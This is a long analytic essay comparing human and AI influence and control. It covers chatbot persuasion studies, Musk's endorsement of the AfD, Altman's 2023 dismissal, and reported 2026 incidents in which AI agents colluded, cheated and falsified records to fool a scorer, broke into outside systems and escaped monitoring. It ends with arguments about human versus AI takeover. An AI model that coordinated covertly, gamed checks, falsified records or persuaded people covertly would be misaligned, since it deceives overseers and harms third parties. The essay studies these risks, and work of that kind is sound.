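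On a finer scale of attitudes, the shifts were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations, so the open conversation was about 11 times as effective by that measure and 21 times by the other. The estimate of the smaller effect is imprecise. With three groups of equal size, a simple comparison of final attitudes would have a standard error of about 0.044 standard deviations, larger than the effect itself. Adjusting for people's earlier views would reduce the error, but the true effect could still be almost zero or a few times larger than the estimate.

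Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political risk, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*, make a similar distinction between receiving a message and accepting it. Two further steps matter if the goal is to change a later decision: the effect has to last, and it has to survive the other side's arguments. The average shift across everyone a persuader tries to influence is then

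$$S = r \times e \times p \times k$$

where $r$ is the share of people who take part in a conversation, $e$ is the immediate shift among them, $p$ is the share of that shift that remains when the decision comes, and $k$ is the share of the remainder that survives counterarguments. Multiplying $S$ by the number of people gives the total influence.

AI campaign messages often engage very few of the people they are sent to. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that one Democratic firm sent over 3 million text messages during the 2026 campaign and got about 35,000 conversations, or roughly 12 for every 1,000 messages. The effects of persuasion also fade, whether the persuader is an AI or a human. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to an undetectable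 0.4. The effect on donations had also disappeared. More of the effect remained after one month in two earlier studies. David Rand, who worked on both, told AFP that about half remained in Britain and a third in the United States (Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025)).

Other people can also undo a chatbot's influence. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 3,996 Americans in which a chatbot could raise belief in a conspiracy theory and later corrections reversed the increase. A warning beforehand can also help. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), some participants saw a card before the conversation that disclosed the chatbot's intent to persuade and showed its exact instructions. The card reduced persuasion by an estimated 2 points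 or more on each of 60 British policy issues.

Disclosure doesn't always weaken a chatbot's influence, though. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), people chose between two virtual funds, one of which was plainly better. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund reduced good choices by almost 30 percentage points, more than paid human advisers did. Its influence was just as strong when participants learned that it belonged to a bank that stood to gain from their choice. One possible reason for the difference is that a general conflict of interest is easier to ignore than the chatbot's actual instructions. People may also have firmer views about politics than about virtual funds.

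The following example uses the response rate of the campaign texts and the two shifts from Velez and colleagues. It assumes that each text goes to a different person, that 15% of each shift lasts, and that opponents reverse half of what is left.

| | Campaign chatbot that texts voters | Assistant that argues covertly |
|---|---|---|
| People it tries to influence | 3,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Share reached ($r$) | 1.17% | 100% |
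| Immediate shift ($e$) | 21 points | 1 point |
| Share that lasts ($p$) | 15% | 15% |
| Share that survives replies ($k$) | 50% | 50% |
| Average shift ($S$) | 0.018 points | 0.075 points |

The open conversation is 21 times as effective per person reached, but the covert assistant has about four times as much total influence because all 3 million people already use it. The result supports Velez and colleagues' conclusion about outside campaigns, which have to find listeners. It is less reassuring about a company that runs a popular assistant, because even a very small shift among tens of millions of people could matter in a close vote.

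Actual elections have so far shown little sign of either effect. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* reports that sponsors, mostly Republican, spent over $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements before the November 2026 vote, which the Democrats won easily. Foreign networks also used AI, but three China-linked groups of accounts on X got most of their attention from within their own circles. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, adds that polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races, the opposite of what a late swing toward the Republicans would have produced.

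Tadepalli is probably right that attention is the bottleneck, but the advertising figures are weak evidence for it. The Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements, and an AI-made video is very different from a 14-minute conversation. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two experiments with 19,145 people that chatbots were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

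### What one powerful person can change

Powerful people have an advantage over AI systems in reach. Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and owns the social network X, had 219 million followers on X in early 2025. In December 2024 he wrote that only the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) could save Germany, and he later interviewed its leader, Alice Weidel, and appeared by video at a rally. The endorsement gives researchers an unusually clear case to study because it was sudden and Musk had no post in the German government.

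Musk directed attention to the party. The Berlin research institute HIIG found that Weidel's following on X jumped around the time of his first endorsement, while other German party leaders' followings grew slowly. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025), an audit of X's default feed, found that Musk's own account appeared more often than any other.

Musk's effect on votes is much harder to find. The AfD won just over 20% in February 2025, about what forecasters had expected in November, before he endorsed it, according to Fortune (2025). The Japan Times (2025) reviewed his posts and the polls, interviewed analysts, and concluded that his support had played little part. A flat trend can't rule out an effect, since the party might have lost support without him. Mediaite's *Germany's Far-Right AfD Thanks Elon Musk After Historic Election Win* reports that the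 party thanked Musk after winning 43.8% in the state of Saxony-Anhalt in September 2026, but its thanks don't establish that he affected the result.

The endorsement had a clearer effect on car sales. Buggle, Butschek and Tenschert (2026), in *Political Identity and Consumer Behaviour*, compared monthly Tesla registrations across Germany's 400 districts. Before the endorsement, sales in right-leaning and left-leaning districts moved in parallel. Afterwards, sales in right-leaning districts rose by up to 30% relative to left-leaning ones. Buggle and colleagues estimate that Tesla sold about 13,000 fewer cars in the first half of 2025 than it otherwise would have, or at least 6,500 fewer if every lost buyer chose another electric car. The total is less certain than the difference between districts, because it would also include the effect of any other problem that affected only Tesla in those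 months, such as a change of model.

Musk's endorsement therefore changed what thousands of people did, but partly against his own interests. He will score much higher on a measure of influence that counts every change he caused than on one that counts only the changes he wanted. The same choice arises when measuring the influence of AI systems. Hackenburg and colleagues measured movement in the direction the persuader was aiming for, so their results can't be compared with an unwanted loss of car sales.

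A person's influence is more comparable to an AI system's when that person controls a platform. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic feed or to a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, the algorithm moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction.

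| Source of influence | Duration | Shift in attitudes (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Openly persuasive chatbot | One conversation | 0.36 |
| X's algorithmic feed | Seven weeks | 0.12 |
| Covertly persuasive chatbot | Eight weeks | 0.034 |

The feed's effect was about three and a half times that of the covert chatbot over a similar period. The comparison is rough because the chatbot argued about one economic policy while the feed affected views on many subjects, and both estimates have wide margins of error. The feed's effect may also last longer. Users who switched to the algorithm began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts would still reach them in a chronological feed. A feed can therefore change whom people listen to for months afterwards, whereas the effect of a conversation fades after it ends. Turning the algorithm off for people who were used to it didn't shift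 their views back. However, the two groups of users had chosen different feeds to begin with, so differences between them may explain part of this result.

The 0.12 is also better read as evidence of how much influence control of a platform gives whoever has it than as a measure of Musk's personal influence. He had bought the company more than six months before the experiment, but an earlier study found that its algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016.

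Evidence about heads of government is thinner. *Instilling Doubts About Truth* (2025) examined posts on X about topics from Vladimir Putin's interview with the American broadcaster Tucker Carlson. At their peak, posts were nearly 200% more frequent than at the previous high, and the number of people writing new ones rose by about 80%. This shows that a president can attract attention, which campaign chatbots struggle to do. But many people post about a speech because they dislike it, so the figures can't show whether Putin changed anyone's mind. A president can also give orders, a power that doesn't depend on changing minds and that no persuasion experiment measures.

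### Is a deployed AI system a rival to its owner?

X's feed algorithm chooses what people read, and its effect could count as the influence of an AI system or of the system's owner. Someone might object that these are the same influence. When a politician hires a speechwriter, we normally credit the speech to the politician, and a campaign's chatbot seems no different. On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether a billionaire or the billionaire's AI has more influence, because the AI's influence belongs to the billionaire.

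The objection is right about most current uses. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book with a search engine or a chatbot, after secretly marking a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Persuasion by the chatbot nearly tripled the rate at which people chose sponsored books. Because those books were picked at random, the chatbot's persuasion plainly served whoever gave it instructions.

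Treating an AI tool as a separate threat from the person who uses it leads to double counting. Suppose a campaign manager would win 100 votes alone and wins 1,000 with a chatbot, which would win none without someone to set it up. The campaign would lose 900 of those votes without the chatbot and all 1,000 without the manager. Each figure is useful for deciding what to restrict, but adding them gives 1,900 votes because 900 are counted twice.

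When someone uses an AI system to influence others, the company that supplies it may share control over that influence. Costello and colleagues found that one model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories, so its developer's choices limited what a user could do with it. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that companies supplying persuasive AI could gain power even if every campaign had equal access, because they can decide which positions their models will defend.

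Some of an AI system's influence may be unintended. Researchers at Princeton audited ChatGPT's political answers before and after the 2026 midterms (CITP Blog, *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for*, 2026). When users named their main concern and asked whom to vote for, or afterwards whom they should have voted for, ChatGPT named a better match in 2 of 576 answers before the election and 34 of 616 after it. Most of those 34 favoured Democrats. Over the same period, the share of answers to voting questions that cited the official information source OpenAI had built into ChatGPT fell from 78% to zero. OpenAI may well have chosen to change the sources, but it may not have wanted the partisan pattern. It would be a mistake to attribute that pattern to the company's aims without more evidence, though the company could still be responsible for it.

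An AI system becomes a rival to its owner when it pursues aims that the owner would reject. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the possibility that a misaligned system could persuade the people who audit it. Such a system wouldn't need money, office or a platform of its own if it could change the mind of someone who had them. A president who relied on one adviser, human or AI, for every decision would give that adviser much of the power of the office.

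## How easily can a person or an AI system be stopped?

An owner who finds that an AI system is pursuing the wrong aims can switch it off, much as a board can dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he was back within days. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic found that AI models under test had broken into other organisations' computers. Anthropic discovered one of these break-ins about seven months after it happened.

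### Limits on people and on AI systems

Some limits on a person work even when nobody suspects anything. A person has one body, needs sleep and eventually dies. Most large schemes also require helpers, any of whom may refuse or talk. Other limits begin only when someone notices a problem. For example, an employer can dismiss a thief, and a court can jail one, only after someone discovers the theft.

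An AI system has fewer built-in limits than a person. It can run day and night in thousands of copies, which can help one another. Its operator has to add limits that work even if nobody notices a problem, such as blocking internet access, withholding passwords or capping the length of each run. Switching the system off, restricting it further and retraining it all depend on someone noticing that something is wrong.

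| Limit | On a person | On an AI system | Works before anyone notices a problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | One body, needs sleep | Computing power and any cap on each run | Yes |
| Need for others | Allies and staff, who may refuse | Machines and electricity; copies may help one another | Partly |
| Barriers set up in advance | Locked doors, second signatures | No internet access, few permissions | Yes, if they hold |
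| Removal | Dismissal | Switching off | No |
| Correction | Warnings, lawsuits | Retraining | No |
| Punishment | Fines, jail | No clear equivalent | Only as a threat |
| End of life | Death | None, because stored copies can last | Yes, for a person |

Fear of punishment can deter people from wrongdoing, even when they would never have been caught. It is harder to see how a threat would restrain an AI system. Arbel and colleagues, discussing legal liability, argued that the law can deter an AI only if the AI has a stable identity and something to lose.

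Death limits a person's power only if nobody inherits it. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports Altman's testimony in May 2026 in a lawsuit that Elon Musk had brought against OpenAI. Altman said that when Musk wanted control of the company in its early years, the other founders asked him what would happen to that control when he died, and Musk answered that maybe it should pass to his children. This is one side's recollection in a bitter case, but control of a company often does outlast its founder. AI models have successors too, and a new version may keep the faults of the old one.

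The time it takes to stop a decision-maker has three parts, which are the time to notice the problem ($t_n$), the time to decide what to do ($t_d$) and the time to carry out the decision ($t_c$). If each of $N$ people or copies does harm at a constant rate $h$, the total harm before they stop is

$$H = N h \,(t_n + t_d + t_c)$$

Suppose a dishonest clerk diverts 500 euros a day. The employer notices after 200 days and takes another 30 to dismiss the clerk, so the loss is 115,000 euros. Now suppose that 1,000 copies of an AI system each divert 500 euros a day, and that the operator notices after 10 days and switches them all off within an hour. The loss is about 5 million euros, even though the operator noticed and stopped the theft far sooner than the employer did. Noticing one day earlier would have saved the operator 500,000 euros, compared with about 21,000 for switching the copies off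 instantly.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. Four years later Sam Altman created a commercial arm that the nonprofit governed, as Fortune (2023) describes. By 2023 Microsoft had bought 49% of that business for $10 billion, according to the business school IMD, but the nonprofit's board could still dismiss Altman as chief executive. He presented this as a safeguard, telling Bloomberg that June, "The board can fire me, I think that's important" (quoted in *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*).

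On November 17, 2023, the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. It also removed his co-founder Greg Brockman from the board. Helen Toner, then a director, later testified that the decision rested on a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, not on any single event. Altman disputes this. He testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

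The dismissal took effect at once, but the board could not control what other people did next. Nearly all of OpenAI's 800 employees signed a letter calling for the board to resign and for Altman to return, Good Morning America reports, and Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department. Many employees had a financial motive as well as loyalty. *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, an essay written shortly afterwards, points out that senior staff were about to receive millions of dollars from a share sale that Altman's departure would have ended. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and director who had been instrumental in the dismissal, also signed the letter. He testified in 2026 that he had wanted to keep the company from being destroyed. Altman returned as chief executive four days after his dismissal.

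The board could dismiss Altman, but it could not deprive him of his supporters or stop Microsoft from offering him a job. If the directors had held firm, they might have been left governing a company with hardly any staff while Altman and his colleagues continued their work at Microsoft. Their legal right to dismiss him gave them much less power than it had seemed to, because using it threatened to destroy the organisation they were responsible for.

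The directors who had voted to dismiss Altman did not lose on every point. Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet* notes that Altman and Brockman returned without their board seats, and that one of those directors, Adam D'Angelo, stayed on. Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter's board, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. The new board also promised an independent investigation.

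Taylor and Summers chose the law firm WilmerHale to conduct the review, according to OpenAI (2023). The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of the findings. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It found that the board had removed him because of a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond, and had not expected to destabilise the company. The new board declared its full confidence in Altman and returned him to the board.

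WilmerHale's two main conclusions are compatible, since a board may be free to dismiss a chief executive without being required to. Neither conclusion settles whether the dismissal was wise. The review is also weaker as independent evidence because the two directors who oversaw it had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, and the public has seen only a summary.

Altman's supporters can cite that review and Taylor's statement that the new board unanimously wanted him to lead. They can also argue that the old board lost because it never gave its staff a convincing reason. Platformer, which did not take Altman's side, likewise concluded that the directors' silence had "doomed them".

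Critics were more troubled by how easily the safeguard failed. The psychologist Gary Marcus thought it a bad sign that investors and employees could overpower the board, whatever its reasons. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord said, "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad." Scientific American's *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* concluded that the nonprofit had proved entirely beholden to commercial interests. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI #12* that Altman's conduct merited dismissal and that the board's power to dismiss him now meant very little in practice.

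These readings disagree about whether a better-prepared board would have won. Mowshowitz thinks it could have, and that Altman prevailed because his opponents made mistakes. If he is right, the board had real power and misused it. But if the staff would have left whatever explanation they heard, the board's power was only formal. One attempt can't settle this, because the directors never tried giving their reasons. Sutskever's change of mind is some evidence that the power was only formal, since he knew the reasons better than almost anyone and still gave in once the company seemed likely to collapse.

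Musk later asked a court to remove Altman from OpenAI's leadership, which the board had tried and failed to do. His lawsuit accused Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's charitable mission, which they denied. Fortune (2026) reports that after three weeks of testimony in 2026, the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. It did not rule on whether his complaint was justified. A court can restrain a powerful person only if somebody sues in time, which in this case meant within three years.

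### The AI break-ins of 2026

Altman's dismissal failed even though the directors knew what they objected to. In the AI incidents of 2026, the companies mostly didn't know there was anything to stop.

In July, OpenAI tested how well several models could attack software by running them as thousands of separate agents, which were supposed to have no contact with one another or the internet. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an improvised message board, and about 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. They ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and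 obtained a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, accounted for about 5% of the activity.

The agents seemed to be trying to get a passing score. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but they believed that an automated scorer would reject answers obtained that way. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. The attack was pointless, because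 OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained.

Some agents called the attack unethical in their recorded reasoning and left, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board in the hours before the attack joined in. The organiser of a human conspiracy that large would have had to worry about informers, but here several agents objected without anyone at OpenAI finding out.

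OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent in training leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet |
| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI starts repairs that also erase the message board |
| July 8 | Agents set up a new message board |
| July 11 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
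| July 13 | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| July 16 | Hugging Face publicly discloses the attack |
| July 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and to start stopping the test runs |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face |

OpenAI's decisive alert came 68 days after the first message. In early July, OpenAI had shut down the agents' means of communication without understanding what it was, and new agents rebuilt it within days. The victim ended the attack on its own systems six days before OpenAI's alert. The attack had already weakened on July 12, when the runs of many agents, including all the main coordinators, ended at about the same time. The investigators don't know why. The remaining activity then shifted to OpenAI's internal network, where agents gained full control of a research cluster.

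OpenAI acted quickly once it understood the problem. It began stopping the runs on the day of the alert, later quarantined the main model, and paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models intended for release. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI says that its current monitoring system, which reads the agents' reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if it had been running on these tests. That is plausible, but it is easier to design a system to detect an incident after the incident has happened.

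Anthropic's incidents were smaller. In seven test runs, four Claude models got into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises, each working alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but an outside partner had left the connection open by mistake. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was similar to its fictional target's, downloading user data and deleting records. An internal research model broke into third-party accounts and stopped when it concluded that the accounts were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 could not abort its task and went on to break into third parties' systems.

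Anthropic judged in September that the models had pursued only the narrow aim of completing the exercise. It found no attempt at concealment and no coordination between agents, but it did find recklessness and biased reasoning, in that the models tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic first suggested that the models simply believed they were in a simulation, but later withdrew that explanation because it relied too heavily on the models' own account. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the targets were real, the model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model may have stopped by chance, since it kept attacking in most replays.

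No one stopped any of these runs in response to the break-ins, because Anthropic discovered the break-ins only by searching old records. On July 30, Anthropic announced that its first search, which covered 141,006 runs, had found three incidents. The incidents involved six runs, or about 1 in 23,500. An employee who read 1,000 of the records at random would have had about a 4% chance of opening one of the six. The search also missed the Opus 4.6 incident from January, which staff found in August while collecting records for METR. Anthropic then screened about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

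People can't read records on that scale, so both companies' cases depended on AI systems to examine other AI systems. Wijk and colleagues used AI agents for much of their analysis, though they describe these agents as often unreliable, and they used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken a small part in the attack. Anthropic also tested one of its new monitors on the Mythos 5 run and found that it would have missed the incident, because it accepted the model's mistaken reasoning that the environment was simulated. Other safeguards, which block dangerous actions as they happen, would have caught the incident.

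Detection may become harder if agents start trying to hide from people. In the OpenAI case, about 7% of the records investigators examined contained falsified entries, apparently small tests of a way to fool the scorer. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, thinks the agents could easily have concealed more if they had been trying to deceive human investigators, and that later agents may not give such a clear warning. A reader replied that "rogue agency" may be the wrong description for systems that were just trying very hard to finish a task. That may be right about the motive, but a falsified record misleads investigators whatever the motive.

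The METR investigation has limits. OpenAI chose the period it covered, and nearly all the records came from July 7 to 13, so the evidence for the earlier warnings and the later attack on OpenAI's network comes from the company's own account. The investigators spent six days on site, could not run the main model and had to let OpenAI remove confidential details, though they state that they mentioned every important redaction. METR had not yet reported anything from its separate investigation of the Anthropic incidents when Anthropic published its assessment.

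### From dismissing a person to switching off an AI

Several writers treated Altman's return as a lesson about AI itself. Roko, in *Why can't you just turn it off?* (2023), argued that the board had tried to "turn off" OpenAI's push towards smarter-than-human AI, and that the AI had won because too many people stood to gain from it. Roko added that people may not take the danger seriously early on, and that by the time they do, the system may be too powerful to switch off.

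*Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* argues that whoever has the authority to shut down an AI system will often have money and a career invested in it. Shutting it down would cause definite losses for customers and shareholders, while the benefit, a lower chance of disaster, would be spread across everyone. Each delay would look reasonable until it was too late. Even a firm decision might be hard to carry out. In 2023, Microsoft ran GPT-4 on its own systems, so OpenAI couldn't have shut down every copy alone. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline after 16 hours in 2016 and then accidentally switched it back on a week later.

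Readers of both essays objected. One of Roko's commenters replied that when people ask why we can't turn it off, they mean the AI, not the company that makes it. Another pointed out that the board had offered no public evidence of wrongdoing, and that employees might have reacted differently if it had. A reader of the other essay thought it had the lesson backwards, because the board did dismiss Altman and lost support only when it failed to give a reason. On that view, switching off an AI would work, "but you better have an actual reason to do it".

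The objectors are right that Altman's case is poor evidence about switching off software. Nobody at OpenAI in 2023 saw an AI system doing harm and decided to leave it on, and Altman could negotiate after his dismissal, which a model that is no longer running can't do. The comparison also assumes that the board was trying to stop something dangerous. Semafor's *What we’ve learned about the robot apocalypse from the OpenAI debacle* (2023) reported that the dismissal was thought to be connected with AI risk, but WilmerHale later concluded that it was not about safety. *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* reported that the interim chief executive wrote within days of the dismissal that it involved no specific disagreement on safety.

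Part of the inference still holds, because it concerns institutions. Altman's supporters played a large part in his return, and an AI system's customers, investors and users could likewise press its owner to restore it, even if the system did nothing. The episode is good evidence that a formal right to stop something can fail when the people who hold that right depend on others who want the activity to continue.

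The July 2026 incident is more direct evidence about AI and, by contrast, suggests that an owner can be willing to act. OpenAI stopped its agents promptly and accepted significant costs and delays to its research. But this was an easy case, because the main model had no customers and the break-in at another company made the reason for stopping it obvious. An owner withdrawing a product that thousands of businesses rely on would face pressure much more like that of November 2023.

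OpenAI's failure before July 19 came more from missing information than from reluctance. A team had seen the warning signs in May, but the managers who led the security response on July 5, the day after the outage began, didn't know about the message board. OpenAI restarted the tests. *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* proposes giving an independent body the power to shut down AI systems. That would help against reluctance, but it would not have helped in this case unless the body had also received the May reports.

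Unlike people, AI systems can also be copied. Altman would have had to leave OpenAI to go to Microsoft, but a copied model can run at both companies. OpenAI could quarantine its research model because it controlled the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A developer that has published a model's weights can't quarantine it, because anyone who downloaded them can keep using them.

Unlike dismissing a person, retraining an AI model can in principle change how every future copy behaves. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. That is a large improvement, but 30% is still far too high to rely on. The newer models attacked only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic can't be sure how they would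 behave on the real internet.

OpenAI has since tried to speed up these decisions. When its monitors raise one of the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, and the company eventually wants such shutdowns to be automatic. The burden of proof is therefore on those who want the activity to continue. In 2023 it was on the directors who wanted to stop Altman, and they failed to meet it. Employers similarly suspend people before an inquiry has established whether they did anything wrong. But the 30 minutes start only when an alert reaches someone, so the rule offers no protection when an agent's reasoning leads the monitor to classify harmful activity as safe.

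## Would a seizure of power by a person be worse than one by an AI system?

A takeover is the seizure of lasting control over a society by one person, a small group or AI systems. It succeeds only if every means of stopping it fails, and nobody knows how often that would happen. Judgments about whether a human or an AI takeover would be worse therefore have to rely on history, psychology and the way companies train AI systems.

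In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson (2025) leans towards the view that a seizure of power by a person would be worse. Davidson calls the piece a rough research note and is not very confident in it, but its way of setting up the comparison is useful even to people who reject the conclusion.

### Davidson's argument

Davidson compares a person who uses AI to take over the world with an AI system that takes over for its own ends. He first compares the average model with the average person. Today's models are kinder, more patient and more honest than most people, and he thinks their training explains why. Evolution favored selfishness whenever people could get away with it, and everyday life often still rewards it. Developers reward models for being helpful and decent, watch them constantly during training, and can monitor their thinking. Davidson admits that training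 models this way may get harder with very capable systems, because developers could accidentally reward them for making their work look better than it is.

The average person would not seize power, and perhaps the average AI system would not either, so the comparison should be between the people and the systems that would. Comparing only these members of each group can reverse which group is worse on average, which is known as a selection effect.

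Davidson first compares people and AI systems using two bell curves that show how good each group's values might be. The AI curve has a higher average but is wider, because we know much less about what future AI systems will value than about what people value. He then assumes that any person or AI system whose values fall below a certain threshold seizes power. More of the AI curve lies far below that threshold, so an AI system that seizes power could be worse than a person who does.

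He then says the line is not quite right, because whether someone seizes power depends mainly on whether they respect the law and other people's freedom and property, and only partly on their long-term goals. A person or AI system that cares only about outcomes has a reason to take over even if the outcomes it wants are good. An AI takeover would therefore show that developers had failed to make the system corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct it or shut it down. It would be weaker evidence that they had failed to give it good values.

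Davidson expects the people most likely to seize power to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others). A person may also be sadistic or vengeful, which seems less likely of an AI system. But people often behave badly to get something else they want, and a ruler with secure power and unlimited wealth would have less reason to. Davidson also gives a lot of weight to competence, because an AI system able to take over would probably avoid disastrous blunders. That advantage is doubtful because, as he points out, a human ruler could follow an AI system's advice.

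His most serious doubt concerns future training. Developers are running out of internet text, so they may train models mostly on tasks a computer can score, such as programming. Such training rewards quick progress and leaving out anything the task doesn't require, and it has little to do with kindness. An AI system with those drives might fill the future with things that have hardly any value to people. The break-ins of 2026 fit this worry better than they fit a fear of malice, since the models seem to have been trying to pass tests and complete exercises.

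### The selection effect in numbers

An example with invented numbers shows when the order reverses. Each person and AI system has a score for how good, by human standards, the world would be under their rule. People's scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and AI systems' scores average 1 with a standard deviation of 3. The 2.3% of people and the 15.9% of AI systems with the least restraint would seize power if they could.

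The spread for people describes how much they actually differ from one another, whereas the spread for AI systems mostly reflects our uncertainty about a system that nobody has built yet. Since all copies of a model share its values, "15.9% of AI systems" is better read as a 15.9% chance that the system will be that unrestrained.

If restraint and values both follow bell curves and have a correlation of $\rho$, the average score of those who seize power is

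$$E[V \mid \text{seizes power}] = \mu - \rho\,\sigma\,\lambda$$

where $\mu$ is the group's average score, $\sigma$ is its standard deviation, and $\lambda$ is how many standard deviations below average in restraint the selected members are. For the lowest 2.3% of a bell curve, $\lambda$ is about 2.37, and for the lowest 15.9% it is about 1.53.

| Correlation between restraint and good values | People who seize power | AI systems that seize power | Worse on average |
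|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | Person |
| 0.3 | −0.7 | −0.4 | Person |
| 0.45 | −1.1 | −1.1 | About equal |
| 0.6 | −1.4 | −1.7 | AI system |
| 1 | −2.4 | −3.6 | AI system |

The bottom row shows Davidson's first picture, in which restraint and good values are perfectly correlated, so any person or AI system with a score below −2 seizes power. The average AI system is better than the average person, yet the AI systems that seize power are much worse than the people who do. With a correlation of 0.3, a seizure is weaker evidence of bad values, and the person is worse. The order reverses at a correlation $\rho$ of about 0.45, where $-2.37\rho = 1 - 4.58\rho$.

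These numbers are invented to illustrate the effect. Nobody knows the correlation for people, let alone for AI systems that don't exist yet. Different averages and spreads would move the crossing point or remove it.

The correlation can also differ between people and AI systems. Davidson's correction in effect assumes that it is high for people, because those who grab power tend to be callous in other ways too, and lower for AI systems, because corrigibility may fail for reasons unrelated to their other values. With correlations of 0.6 for people and 0.3 for AI systems, the averages are −1.4 and −0.4, so the person is clearly worse. Swapping the two correlations changes the averages to −0.7 and −1.7, which makes the AI system clearly worse.

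Readers on the forum LessWrong mostly disputed a different number, the AI systems' head start. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote there in reply to *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* that Davidson was right if alignment turns out to be easy and wrong if it is hard. Hubinger expected it to be hard because companies were moving towards reinforcement learning that rewards results. Davidson asked whether this affected how bad an AI takeover would be or only how likely it was, and Hubinger said both. In the example, lowering the AI average from 1 to 0 while keeping the shares the same makes the AI system worse at every correlation above zero.

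Another commenter expected any AI system able to take over to have close to random goals. On this view, a clever enough system behaves well in training whatever its goals, because good behaviour is rewarded, so training cannot separate good goals from bad ones. The correlation between taking over and having bad values is then low, because the values of such systems are already expected to be very bad on average. Davidson's point about corrigibility does not address this view.

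In the note, Davidson also argues that AI systems will at least care about things people can understand, because the world divides naturally into concepts that both use. One critic answered by citing networks that learned the wrong goal in training, such as one that learned to identify rulers instead of tumours. That example fits Davidson's claim, since the network's goal was easy to understand, but it also shows that an understandable goal can be useless to a patient.

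### The people most likely to seize power

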